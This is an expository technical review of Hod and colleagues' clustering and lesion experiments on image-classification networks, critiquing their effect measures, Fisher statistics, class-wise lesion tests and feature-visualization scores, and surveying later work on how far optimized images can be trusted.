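The function 2x/(x + m) is concave, so it flattens as x grows. Raising x from m to 2m adds 0.33, but lowering it from m to 0 subtracts 1. Values spread evenly around m therefore average less than 1. If lesioning any group, clustered or random, has an even chance of causing no damage or two points of damage, then m is about 1 and the measure averages (0 + 1.33)/2, or 0.67, even though the subclusters and their controls come from the same distribution. The bias depends on the spread. If the standard deviation of the damage is half its mean, the measure averages about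 0.94 by chance.

Hod and colleagues highlight effect measures that are more than two standard errors from 1 in the direction that indicates specialization. When high values indicate specialization, the bias usually makes this standard hard to meet, so a highlighted result is stronger evidence than it looks. Values below 1 are weak evidence that clusters are worse than random groups, because an effect measure of 0.9 could come from clusters that are worse, no different, or even slightly better.

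Another feature of the calculation has the opposite effect. If lesioning a subcluster improves accuracy, x is negative, and the researchers replace it with zero. This usually raises the score, although they describe it as conservative. For x = −0.5m, the formula gives −2, but replacing x with zero gives 0. The replacement lowers the score when x is below −m, where the formula gives a meaningless positive number. Chance can then produce an average above 1. If nine lesions in ten reduce accuracy by 0.2 points and the tenth improves it by 0.8, the mean damage is 0.1 and the effect measure is 1.2.

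The mean of the controls can also be negative, but the stated rule covers only x. For example, random lesions matched to subcluster 3-2 of the Fashion-MNIST network improved accuracy by 0.19 points on average. With x = 4.33, the formula then gives 2.09, which is outside its supposed range.

One could easily get a better reference point than 1 by treating each random subcluster as if it were the real one, scoring it against the other 18, and averaging the results. That average would show what chance produces for the actual network and measure, including the effects of concavity and of setting negative values to zero.

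### Subclusters that share a layer

The chi-squared test assumes that the percentiles in a network are independent, but the subclusters of one layer divide up a fixed set of neurons, so an influential neuron in one subcluster can't be in another.

This could make the test either more or less conservative. In the simplest case, each neuron contributes a fixed amount of damage, so a high-damage neuron assigned to one subcluster is unavailable to the others. Chi and colleagues list sampling without replacement among the standard sources of negative association, in which high values of some variables tend to go with low values of others. The sum of negatively associated variables varies no more than it would if they were independent. Chance would then produce extreme Fisher statistics less often, making the test even more conservative.

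Lesion effects aren't necessarily additive. Suppose two neurons cancel each other's errors, so that losing one does harm but losing both does not. Both subclusters look important if the neurons are in different ones, but neither does if they are in the same one. The subclusters' percentiles therefore tend to rise and fall together, and false alarms become more likely.

The test can also overcount evidence when a cluster spans several layers. If one subcluster only passes on what another in the previous layer sends it, both may beat their controls for the same reason, but the test counts them as two separate results. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in Hod and colleagues' networks, so a p-value of 0.02 from this test deserves caution. Their smallest p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰, would probably remain significant after any plausible correction, though this is a judgement based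 on their size, not a calculation.

For subclusters within a layer, one could avoid assuming independence by repeatedly shuffling all of the layer's neurons into groups of the same sizes as the real subclusters. Computing a Fisher statistic for each shuffle would give a chance distribution that accounts for the dependence between subclusters.

Shuffling neurons tests only whether the grouping is better than chance in a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing against the same analysis run on a network with random weights. This comparison would reveal little for lesion tests, because an untrained classifier has almost no accuracy to lose. It would be more informative for coherence tests, since neurons can respond to the same parts of an image even before training.

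## Do lesioned clusters cost some classes more than others?

Hod and colleagues measured the damage from each lesion both over all the test images and separately for each class, because an overall drop in accuracy can't show whether a network has stopped recognizing shirts or has become slightly worse at everything. If only some classes depend on what a subcluster does, lesioning it should reduce accuracy more for those classes than for the rest.

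### The networks and the clusterings

They lesioned five kinds of network:

- multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, which classify about 98% of test images correctly;
- small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels, also trained on MNIST, which reach about 99%;
- networks of the VGG design, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and a penalty on large weights, which reach 83 to 87%;
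- VGG-16, a pretrained ImageNet network that also has 13 convolutional layers;
- ResNet-18, a pretrained ImageNet network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers.

The researchers clustered every network in four ways. They based the edges on either weights or correlated activity, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They used 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. Layer-by-layer clustering used only the links between a layer and its neighbours. To make the two comparable, they gave each layer as many clusters as whole-network clustering had produced there. With five kinds of network, this made 20 conditions.

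In the convolutional networks, the clustering covered only the convolutional layers, not the fully connected layers between them and the output.

### The class-wise range

For each class i, let Δᵢ be the accuracy on that class before the lesion minus the accuracy after it. The class-wise range is the largest of these drops minus the smallest:

class-wise range = max Δᵢ − min Δᵢ.

Take an invented network that sorts pictures into three classes, with equally many test images in each, and two different lesions:

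| Class | Intact accuracy | After lesion A | Drop | After lesion B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 90% | 60% | 30 | 78% | 12 |
| Coats | 85% | 80% | 5 | 74% | 11 |
| Boots | 95% | 97% | −2 | 85% | 10 |

Both lesions lower overall accuracy by 11 points, so they have the same importance. Lesion A has a class-wise range of 30 − (−2) = 32 and lesion B has a range of 2. Hod and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign of coherence, reasoning that the neurons in the group work together to get particular classes right.

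A wide range can come from a large drop in one class or in several. Drops of 30, 0 and 0 give the same range as drops of 30, 30 and 0. The range also depends on how much damage the lesion does. If every class's drop doubles, the range doubles too, though the cluster is no more specialized.

Severe lesions are even harder to interpret. Suppose a lesion leaves the invented network guessing at random, and it gets a third of each class right. The drops are about 57, 52 and 62 points, and the range is 10. If the network instead calls every picture a boot, the drops are 90, 85 and −5, and the range is 95. We can't learn much from either range about what the lesioned neurons did. Comparing each subcluster with random groups of the same size only partly solves this problem, because the subclusters often do more damage than the random groups.

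### Important, but not for particular classes

Each cell below gives the Fisher statistic, which is about 0.98 by chance, followed by the effect measure. For overall accuracy:

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.123 | 2.05 / 1.061 | 1.46 / 0.883 | 1.69 / 0.929 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.837 | 1.10 / 0.814 | 1.73 / 1.078 | 1.46 / 0.939 |
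| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.682 | 1.15 / 0.808 | 1.40 / 0.926 | 1.56 / 0.956 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.205 | 2.15 / 1.168 | 1.89 / 1.129 | 1.66 / 1.063 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.926 | 1.29 / 0.971 | 1.30 / 0.979 | 1.31 / 0.971 |

For the class-wise range:

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.91 / 0.701 | 0.91 / 0.676 | 1.00 / 0.646 | 1.03 / 0.687 |
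| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 / 0.527 | 0.94 / 0.635 | 0.70 / 0.543 | 0.92 / 0.625 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.12 / 0.407 | 1.27 / 0.692 | 0.97 / 0.679 | 1.03 / 0.695 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49 / 0.790 | 0.56 / 0.825 | 0.63 / 0.859 | 0.70 / 0.876 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.13 / 0.957 | 0.99 / 0.971 | 0.92 / 0.977 | 0.96 / 0.967 |

For overall accuracy, the Fisher statistic was significant in 19 of the 20 conditions. The exception was the small convolutional network with its weights clustered layer by layer (p = 0.063). The effect measure was more than two standard errors above 1 in only five conditions: all four clusterings of VGG-16 and one of the perceptrons. It was below 1 in 13 conditions. So clustering almost always finds some groups that matter more than random ones, but outside VGG-16 the typical group usually doesn't matter more than a random one.

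The Fisher statistic for the class-wise range was significant in two of the 20 conditions, and the effect measure did not exceed 1 in any of them. Both significant results come from the same five CIFAR-10 networks, clustered by weights in two ways, so they aren't independent.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod et al., 2022), a workshop paper from the same group, describes image networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The lesion results support "locally specialized" only if importance counts as specialization.

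### Two networks that fail differently

VGG-16 has the highest accuracy statistic, 2.54, and the lowest class-wise statistic, 0.49. Lesioning its subclusters does more damage than lesioning random groups, and the damage is spread more evenly over the classes. The one-sided p-value for the class-wise range rounds to 1.00, so chance alone would almost always produce a higher statistic. The same holds for the other three clusterings of this network.

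One explanation is that nearly every class depends on what VGG-16's subclusters compute. Another is that lesioning them harms the network so much that every class loses most of its accuracy, which can narrow the range, as in the random-guessing example. The published tables contain only summary statistics, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

Hod and colleagues conclude more generally that subclusters tended to be less coherent with respect to class than random groups. The VGG-16 results support this well, but the perceptron results don't, because their Fisher statistics, from 0.91 to 1.03, are close to chance. The perceptrons' effect measures of about 0.7 look low, but the formula is biased downwards when the damage varies a lot between groups.

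The CIFAR-10 networks clustered by weights show the opposite pattern. Their class-wise statistic is high, at 2.12, but their effect measure of 0.407 is the lowest in either table. The two measures can disagree this way when a few subclusters are specialized and many are not, but that can't fully explain the result here.

A subcluster with a wider range than all 19 of its controls also has a wider range than their mean, so it scores above 1 on the effect measure. The average score is 0.407, so at most 41% of the subclusters can have ranked above all their controls. If 41% did and the rest ranked last, the Fisher statistic would be about 1.5. The actual statistic is 2.12, so many subclusters must have outranked most of their controls while having a much narrower range than the controls' mean.

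This can happen if a few controls are extreme. Suppose 17 random lesions change almost nothing and two hit a crucial channel. A subcluster with a tiny class-wise range could then rank third out of 20 and still score close to 0 on the effect measure. Ties could also contribute. If neither the subcluster nor its controls affect any class, all the ranges are zero, and a rule that counts only controls with strictly wider ranges would rank the subcluster first. Hod and colleagues don't explain how they ranked ties.

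So the most impressive class-wise statistic in the table is weak evidence that these networks contain groups of neurons specialized for particular classes. Some of the subclusters may well be class-specific, but checking this would require looking at their individual ranges.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen clusters

The choice of 16 clusters was somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the analysis of the CIFAR-10 networks with 8 and 12. The Fisher statistics changed little:

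| Clustering | Overall accuracy (8, 12, 16 clusters) | Class-wise range (8, 12, 16 clusters) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.85, 1.63, 1.50 | 1.94, 2.01, 2.12 |
| Weights, by layer | 1.03, 1.05, 1.15 | 1.17, 1.09, 1.27 |
| Activity, whole network | 1.49, 1.44, 1.40 | 0.98, 1.04, 0.97 |
| Activity, by layer | 1.77, 1.57, 1.56 | 0.93, 0.96, 1.03 |

The effect measure for the class-wise range stayed below 1 throughout. With 8 clusters and network-wide clustering by weights, it was 0.270 and the Fisher statistic was 1.94, so the odd combination isn't limited to 16 clusters.

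The check does weaken one of the 19 passes for overall accuracy. With weights clustered layer by layer, the statistic for 16 clusters was 1.15, which only just passed (p = 0.021, against a cut-off of 0.025). With 8 or 12 clusters, it was close to the chance value. The researchers report this comparison only for the CIFAR-10 networks, so it doesn't show whether VGG-16's results depend on having 32 clusters.

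### Why Filan calls this a negative result

In his dissertation, Filan describes the absence of structures especially useful for particular classes as a negative result that is "in some tension" with the standard view of neurons as feature detectors. Some features that people can understand, such as wheels or fur, should matter more for some classes than for others, so a network that loses its wheel detectors should get worse at recognizing trucks but not frogs.

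The argument also assumes that the clustering groups together neurons with similar relevance to the classes. If wheel detectors are scattered over many clusters, lesioning any one cluster might not reduce accuracy on trucks more than a random lesion would, even if every neuron is a perfect feature detector. The negative result is therefore evidence against the combination of the standard view and this assumption, and the assumption would be easier to give up.

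*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of network, a general-purpose audio model. Silencing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz affected the model's performance on individual genres more than silencing random neurons did, and it improved accuracy on country and pop. Evidently, some neurons can matter more for some classes than for others. But the researchers chose these neurons for their association with particular classes of sound, whereas spectral clustering by weights uses no information about classes.

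Filan sees a second difficulty for the standard view in networks he trained to predict reward in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. One network had a mean squared error of 0.046 on test data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward. Yet Filan could not accurately recover the distance between the player and the coin from a linear combination of its activations, and the networks predicted high rewards for images of random pixels. He acknowledges that his conclusion about distance may have been too hasty, since a network could represent some other quantity that rises or falls with distance. This evidence is about features rather than clusters, so it doesn't help explain why the lesions hurt classes so evenly.

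### Sub-tasks that every class needs

A cluster can have a clear function unrelated to any particular class. Suppose that, in a network that adds two handwritten digits modulo 10, one cluster processes only the left digit. Each possible sum can arise from any left digit, so lesioning that cluster should reduce accuracy on all ten classes about equally. The class-wise range would be small even though the cluster was perfectly specialized.

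Something similar may happen in ordinary image networks, where many classes depend on the same edges and textures. Hod and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, partly because their feature visualizations gave better results than the class-wise lesions. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* adds some support. It grouped neurons either by how they respond to changes in the input or by how changes in their activity affect the output, and the two sets of groups agreed little. Neurons that detect similar things therefore do not necessarily matter for the same classes.

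But losing a feature that many classes share can still produce a wide range of damage across classes, for example if nine classes out of ten need it and the tenth doesn't. The explanation works only if nearly all the classes depend on the cluster to a similar degree, or if random groups cause equally uneven damage. That is plausible for edges, but less so for wheels.

### Few images per class

The class-wise range depends on only the two most extreme classes, so it is sensitive to noise. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its standard validation set has 50 images of each, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points. Suppose a lesion makes the network fail on a random tenth of the images, regardless of class. By chance, some classes will have no failures and the worst will have about 13 out of 50, so the expected range is about 26 points. With ten classes of 1,000 images each,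 as in CIFAR-10, it would be only about 3 points.

Noise of this size could easily hide a moderate preference for certain classes, and it may be why ResNet-18's class-wise results are so close to chance. It can't explain VGG-16's Fisher statistic of 0.49, because random groups are subject to the same noise, which pushes the statistic towards 0.98. Noise is also a poor explanation for the MNIST networks' results, since MNIST has only ten classes, with about 1,000 test images each.

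One could reduce the problem by using all the classes instead of the two extremes. For example, a researcher could split the test images in half, calculate each class's drop in each half, and check whether the same classes have the largest drops in both. Differences that reflect real preferences rather than luck would show up in both halves.

### Layers close to the output

Class-specific neurons are most likely to occur near the output, where the network has to choose between classes. Hod and colleagues left out the convolutional networks' fully connected layers, where a class-wise test had the best chance of succeeding. They also combined the results from all the layers they tested. If one layer out of 13 were perfectly class-specific, so that each of its subclusters beat every control, and the other 12 were at chance, the Fisher statistic would be only about 1.19 (assuming equally many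 subclusters per layer). Separate results for each layer would show whether the combined statistic is hiding a class-specific layer.

The perceptron results weaken this objection. The researchers clustered all of the perceptrons' hidden layers, including the last, and still found no overall sign of class-specific damage.

### Later work on clusters and classes

Later researchers also compared a network's accuracy on each class with and without individual clusters, but in networks trained to have separate clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that ordinary pretrained models form highly entangled clusters, and that training the clusters to interact less did not make them more specialized by task. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) had presented such training as an aid to interpretability in *Training Neural Networks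 for Modularity aids Interpretability*, but Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025. For ordinarily trained networks, Hod and colleagues' tests of 20 conditions remain the main evidence on whether clusters in the wiring serve particular classes.

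## Do the neurons in a cluster respond to the same features?

Class-wise lesions can miss a feature that many classes share. Hod and colleagues ran a second kind of coherence test, which leaves the network intact. For each subcluster, they generated an image that excites its neurons as strongly as possible. This image should excite every neuron if they all respond to the same feature, but it will excite some much more than others if they respond to different features.

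### Making an image for a group of neurons

Researchers usually apply this technique, feature visualization, to one neuron at a time. Training changes a network's weights to suit the images, whereas feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Start with random noise and run it through the trained network.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the activation of the chosen neurons, and by how much.
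3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat.

This procedure is gradient ascent. For a subcluster of n neurons, Hod and colleagues maximize

|a₁(x)| + … + |aₙ(x)|,

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x before the ReLU. A convolutional channel has an activation at every position, so they add up the absolute values over its whole map.

Because of the absolute values, driving a neuron far below zero counts as much as driving it far above. This is consistent with the clustering, which also ignores signs. But it makes "shared feature" a looser term, because the best image for a group may excite half of its neurons and inhibit the other half.

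They took 100 steps for each image. Between steps they randomly shifted and rescaled the image, and for the ImageNet networks they also rotated it, which discourages patterns that work only at one exact position. They added no penalty to make the images look natural. They tested the same kinds of network as in the lesion experiments, except that VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, replaced ResNet-18.

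### The visualization score and the output entropy

The visualization score is the value of the sum for the finished image. A simplified case shows why it should reflect shared features. Suppose each neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels. The squares of its weights add up to 1, and so do the squares of the pixel values in any allowed image. A neuron's activation is then at most 1, which it reaches when the image matches its weights. Ten neurons with identical weights can all reach 1 on the same image, for a score of 10. If the ten sets of weights are orthogonal, the best image is an even mixture of ten patterns, and the score is √10, or about 3.2. Groups with partly similar weights score between these values.

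For the second measure, the researchers showed the finished image to the whole network, which assigns a probability to each class. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

measures how undecided the network is. With ten classes, it is 0 if one class gets all the probability, 0.69 if two classes get half each, and 2.30 if all ten are equally likely. Low entropy suggests that the subcluster's preferred image belongs to a particular class.

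The two measures can give different results. For example, a subcluster that responds to a texture found on many kinds of object should have a high score, but its image need not favour any class.

### Which clusters passed

Each cell gives the Fisher statistic (about 0.98 by chance) and then the effect measure. For the visualization score:

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
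|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.003 | 1.21 / 1.024 | 1.34 / 1.020 | 1.36 / 1.026 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 / 0.998 | 1.02 / 1.004 | 1.09 / 0.933 | 1.05 / 0.925 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.871 | 1.00 / 1.013 | 2.34 / 1.327 | 2.67 / 1.379 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.043 | 1.90 / 1.076 | 1.83 / 1.066 | 1.85 / 1.056 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.061 | 2.23 / 1.099 | 1.87 / 1.046 | 2.01 / 1.081 |

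For the output entropy, where an effect measure below 1 suggests coherence:

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.92 / 1.105 | 1.23 / 0.931 | 1.15 / 0.997 | 1.12 / 1.011 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.93 / 1.026 | 0.99 / 1.007 | 0.90 / 1.025 | 0.98 / 0.970 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 / 1.124 | 0.97 / 0.992 | 1.08 / 0.950 | 1.12 / 0.930 |
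| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.19 / 0.998 | 1.06 / 0.991 | 1.07 / 1.000 | 0.98 / 1.001 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.03 / 1.003 | 1.00 / 1.001 | 1.10 / 0.996 | 0.98 / 1.004 |

The Fisher statistic for the visualization score was significant in seven of the ten conditions based on weights and eight of the ten based on activity. Four of the five conditions where it was not significant used the small convolutional networks, which had no significant result with any clustering. The fifth used the CIFAR-10 networks with their weights clustered by layer.

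The effect measure was more than two standard errors above 1 in 14 conditions, compared with only five for overall accuracy in the lesion tests. So in most networks the typical subcluster, not just a few exceptional ones, is more coherent than a random group. Most of the differences are small, though. A typical subcluster scores roughly 9 to 22% higher than its controls in the two ImageNet networks, and at most about 5% higher in the perceptrons. The difference is large only for the activity-based clusters of the CIFAR-10 networks, which score about twice as high as random groups.

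In the small convolutional networks, activity-based subclusters scored about 13% lower than random groups, even though the same clusterings clearly passed the lesion test. Hod and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

The entropy measure was significant in only four conditions, three with perceptrons and one with a clustering of the CIFAR-10 networks. One of the four had a p-value of 0.025, exactly at the cut-off, and another had an effect measure of 1.011, although coherent clusters should score below 1. The effect measure is also biased downward, which makes clusters look more coherent because low entropy indicates coherence. Values such as 0.996 are therefore very weak evidence of coherence.

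Repeating the CIFAR-10 tests with 8 and 12 clusters changed little. The activity-based clusterings still had Fisher statistics between 2.3 and 2.8 for the visualization score, and clustering the weights by layer still gave values near or below chance, at 0.83 and 0.96.

Hod and colleagues conclude that subclusters are coherent with respect to input features but not class, which agrees with the results of their class-wise lesions.

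### A task with two known parts

Nobody knows the true sub-tasks of an ImageNet network, so we can't check whether a cluster that passes matches one of them. The networks that added side-by-side digits come closer to allowing this check, because one might expect neurons near the input to specialize in one digit or the other.

Later neurons have to combine the two halves of the image. Hod and colleagues point out that a layer of 100 neurons is enough, one for each pair of digits. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 from each of its two digits, so it is active only when both are present. Such a neuron can't specialize in one half, which is a good reason to look at the first layer.

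For this experiment, the researchers used a different kind of picture, adapted from Watanabe's work. For each first-layer neuron, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each pixel's brightness and the neuron's activation across the test images. They then arranged the correlations as a picture, which shows the parts of the image where brightness is related to the neuron's activation. This method doesn't require optimization or artificial images.

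They averaged the pictures of the neurons in each cluster to get one picture per cluster, but first they flipped the signs of some pictures to keep opposite ones from canceling out. For example, if one neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with every pixel on the left and another has −0.5, the two follow the same part of the image, yet their average is blank. To decide which signs to flip, they went through the neurons 20 times. For each neuron, they added up the cosines between its picture and all the others (a cosine is 1 for pictures with the same pattern and −1 for exact negatives) and flipped the sign of its picture if the total was negative.

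Almost every cluster favoured one half of the image, whichever way the researchers clustered the network. They compared each cluster with four random groups, but only by eye. They could easily have measured how strongly each group favoured one half, for example by comparing the total size of the correlations in the two halves.

Averaging can make a group look more specialized than its neurons are. If one neuron correlates positively with both halves of the image, and another correlates positively with the left half and negatively with the right, their correlations with the right half cancel out and the average looks like a detector for the left digit. This can also happen in random groups, so it probably doesn't account for the difference between them and the clusters.

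The weight-based result is also less surprising than it may seem, because the graph of a perceptron includes the input pixels, so a neuron with strong weights from the left half tends to be clustered with the left-hand pixels. The experiment is still a useful check that the clustering recovers a division that makes sense for the task, but it doesn't test the visualization score, because Hod and colleagues report no scores for these networks. Nobody has shown that the score would pick out the clusters that read the left digit.

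### Where a high score can come from

Clusters built from correlated activity should pass almost by construction. The algorithm groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, or in opposition, on real images, and the score measures whether a single image can drive them all at once. The small convolutional networks failed, so a pass isn't guaranteed, but it mostly confirms that the correlations carry over to artificial images.

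Weight-based clusters are stronger evidence than activity-based ones because the clustering uses no images. In VGG-16 and VGG-19 they did about as well as the activity-based clusters. Hod and colleagues report no clear difference between the clustering methods in general, but the CIFAR-10 networks look like a clear exception, with effect measures of 0.87 and 1.01 for weight-based clusters and 1.33 and 1.38 for activity-based ones.

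Even in weight-based clusters, neurons in the same layer will often respond to the same images. The algorithm groups them because they have strong links to the same neurons in neighbouring layers, so they tend to share inputs. Shared inputs don't guarantee similar responses, because the graph ignores the signs of the weights. A neuron that adds two inputs and a neuron that subtracts one from the other have the same connections in the graph, but an image that makes the inputs equal can activate the first arbitrarily strongly and leave the second at zero.

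The visualization score also depends on the size of the activations, which is a more serious problem. In a ReLU network, you can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and leave every output of the network unchanged. Doing so doubles the neuron's contribution to the score. In the simplified case above, ten unrelated neurons with weights four times as large would score 12.6, compared with 10 for the ten identical neurons. The random controls match a subcluster's size and layer, but not how large its neurons' activations can get.

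As in the idle-neuron example, sorting strongly activated neurons from weakly activated ones can alone raise the Fisher statistic. It can't easily raise the effect measure above 1, because the subclusters divide up a fixed layer, so high totals in some are offset by low totals in others. It could still do so if the strong neurons gathered in the smallest subclusters, since every subcluster counts equally in the average. The weight-based clusters of VGG-16 and VGG-19 had effect measures from 1.04 to 1.10, so sorting by activation strength probably doesn't fully explain those results, and shared features are the natural explanation.

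The CIFAR-10 networks are different. Their one weight-based pass has a Fisher statistic of 1.46 and an effect measure of 0.871, the combination sorting would produce. This clustering showed the same combination in both lesion measures. This may be because the penalty on large weights shrank some channels almost to nothing, and the clustering separated these from the rest. Comparing the weights of the subclusters could test this explanation.

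Dividing each neuron's activation by the highest value it reaches on an image made for that neuron alone would largely remove the problem. In the simplified case, ten identical neurons would then average 1 and ten unrelated neurons would average 0.32, regardless of the size of their weights. Listing the individual values would also show whether two or three neurons supply most of a group's total.

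Near-duplicate neurons could also cause high scores. Hod and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or the weight penalty to address this, but the visualization results they print for the retrained networks are identical to the lesion results. This looks like a copying error, which Filan repeats in his dissertation, so the check can't be used for the visualization score.

Finally, Hod and colleagues print a few example images, but nobody judged whether a cluster's image showed anything recognizable, or whether images made separately for each of its neurons looked alike. The score does not depend on whether anyone can describe the pattern in an image.

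### Can optimized images be trusted?

Gradient ascent can produce very high activations with images that show nothing recognizable. Filan applied it to his reward-predicting networks for CoinRun, where the largest real reward is 10. Images optimized from noise got predicted rewards of between 200 and 1,200. When he started from a real frame, the prediction rose to 50 after 8 steps and to 1,401 after 128, when random-looking pixels covered nearly the whole picture. Scrambling the pixels of the images made from noise typically cut their predicted rewards to between 2 and 18. The arrangement of the pixels therefore mattered, but Filan couldn't work out what it represented.

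Several experiments have measured how much people learn from such images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that strongly excite one channel of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network. The participants then chose which of two new photographs also excites the channel. Guessing would give 50%. With optimized images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

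A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. When participants saw only one example image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs. The single-image result is the relevant one for clusters because Hod and colleagues made one image per subcluster.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), optimized images helped people predict what would excite a channel, but only a little, and no more than photographs did. Advocates of optimized images argue that these images isolate what causes a neuron to respond, whereas a photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and grass all at once. The study tested this with 323 crowdworkers. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph with a square patch covering a different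 part of each, and participants chose the copy that they thought would excite the channel more. They were right about 67% of the time after seeing optimized images, 66 to 67% after other kinds of example, and 60% after no examples.

These studies concern what people can read from an image. The visualization score doesn't depend on anyone reading it, but it does assume that neurons which respond together to an artificial image also do so on real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give reasons to doubt this. They made images for the output neurons of Inception-V1, whose correct interpretation is known because each stands for one class. They then compared the activations in every layer for three kinds of pair:

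- two photographs of the same class;
- photographs of two different classes;
- a photograph and the optimized image for its class.

On the similarity scale, photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class. In those layers, the optimized image for "cat" and a cat photograph activate the network about as differently as a pizza photograph and a cat photograph do. The similarity rises only in the last third.

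Geirhos and colleagues also built networks to defeat the method. In one, a small added circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimized image and switches the neuron's behaviour accordingly. This let them turn the output neurons' optimized images into arbitrary pictures, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 channels produce nearly the same optimized image with no change in accuracy. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such circuits, but they show that a neuron's optimized image can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

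Their theorems explain why. Feature visualization finds the input that maximizes a function, but the same input can maximize many different functions. Even someone who knows which inputs give a neuron's highest and lowest activations can't reliably predict whether its activation on a new image will be closer to the highest or the lowest. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it comes from a trained neural network, doesn't help. The same applies to groups of neurons, because two groups can have the same best image and score but respond differently to every photograph.

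They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. By that advice, the score can be used to choose clusters for closer study, but a pass shouldn't be treated as proof of a shared feature. The assumption behind the score could also be tested with little extra work by measuring how strongly the neurons in each weight-based subcluster correlate on photographs and comparing the results with those for random groups. Hod and colleagues had already calculated these correlations to build their activity graphs.

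A newer method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), adjusts an image until its activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those of real images that excite the neuron. It gives more weight to the activations that matter for that neuron. This approach penalizes the repeated patterns that maximizing activation tends to reward. In a study with 58 people, participants rated these images higher than those from earlier methods and described the classes more accurately in their own words. The method also works for a weighted combination of neurons, so in principle it could visualize a subcluster.

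Part of the improvement comes from building in information from real images, so a clear picture may reflect those images as much as the neurons. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes scores for the plausibility, realism and transferability of optimized images, but states that none is enough by itself.

The VITAL experiments are also relevant to the entropy measure. Görgün and colleagues took images optimized for one class and checked whether the network assigned them to that class. ResNet-50 did so for only 21% of images made with a standard maximization method and 29% of those made with a more recent one, MACO. For DenseNet-121, the figures were 16% and 9%. If a network usually gives some other label to an image made for a class, we can't learn much about class from the label it gives an image made for a middle-layer subcluster. The poor entropy results are therefore weak evidence against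 class-specific clusters, and the class-wise lesions deserve more weight because they use real test images.

Larger networks don't seem any easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports human tests on nine vision models, which found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets. Newer designs appeared even harder to interpret than older ones.

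### Real images and written descriptions

Photographs outperform optimized images in human tests, so the simplest alternative is to collect the real images that most excite a group of neurons. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cuts images into patches of various sizes and records the patches that most excite each neuron. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so *NeurFlow* sorts each neuron's patches into sets that the network represents similarly. It then describes a group by the sets its members have in common. If the neurons in a weight-based subcluster had no patches in common, that would also be informative, because it would suggest that they respond to different features.

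Someone still has to judge whether the images belong together. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) used an intruder test, in which people tried to spot the one image that didn't belong with the others. To adapt this to clusters, a researcher could mix images that excite the neurons of one subcluster with one image that excites a random neuron from the same layer. If people find the intruder more often for real subclusters than for random ones, the neurons in the real subclusters respond to something in common that people can see.

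Models that process both images and text can do some of this work. *DUNE* (2026) shows three such models two grids, each containing the nine images that most excite a unit, and asks which grid better captures a single nameable concept. Putting a subcluster in one grid and a random group in the other would directly replace the visualization score, with chance at 50%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) uses a language model as a similar judge for text. The model sees examples from two clusters of a single neuron's activity and decides which cluster a new example came from. The paper's reason for this test is that activity can be divided into clusters that aren't coherent, or that people can't even tell apart.

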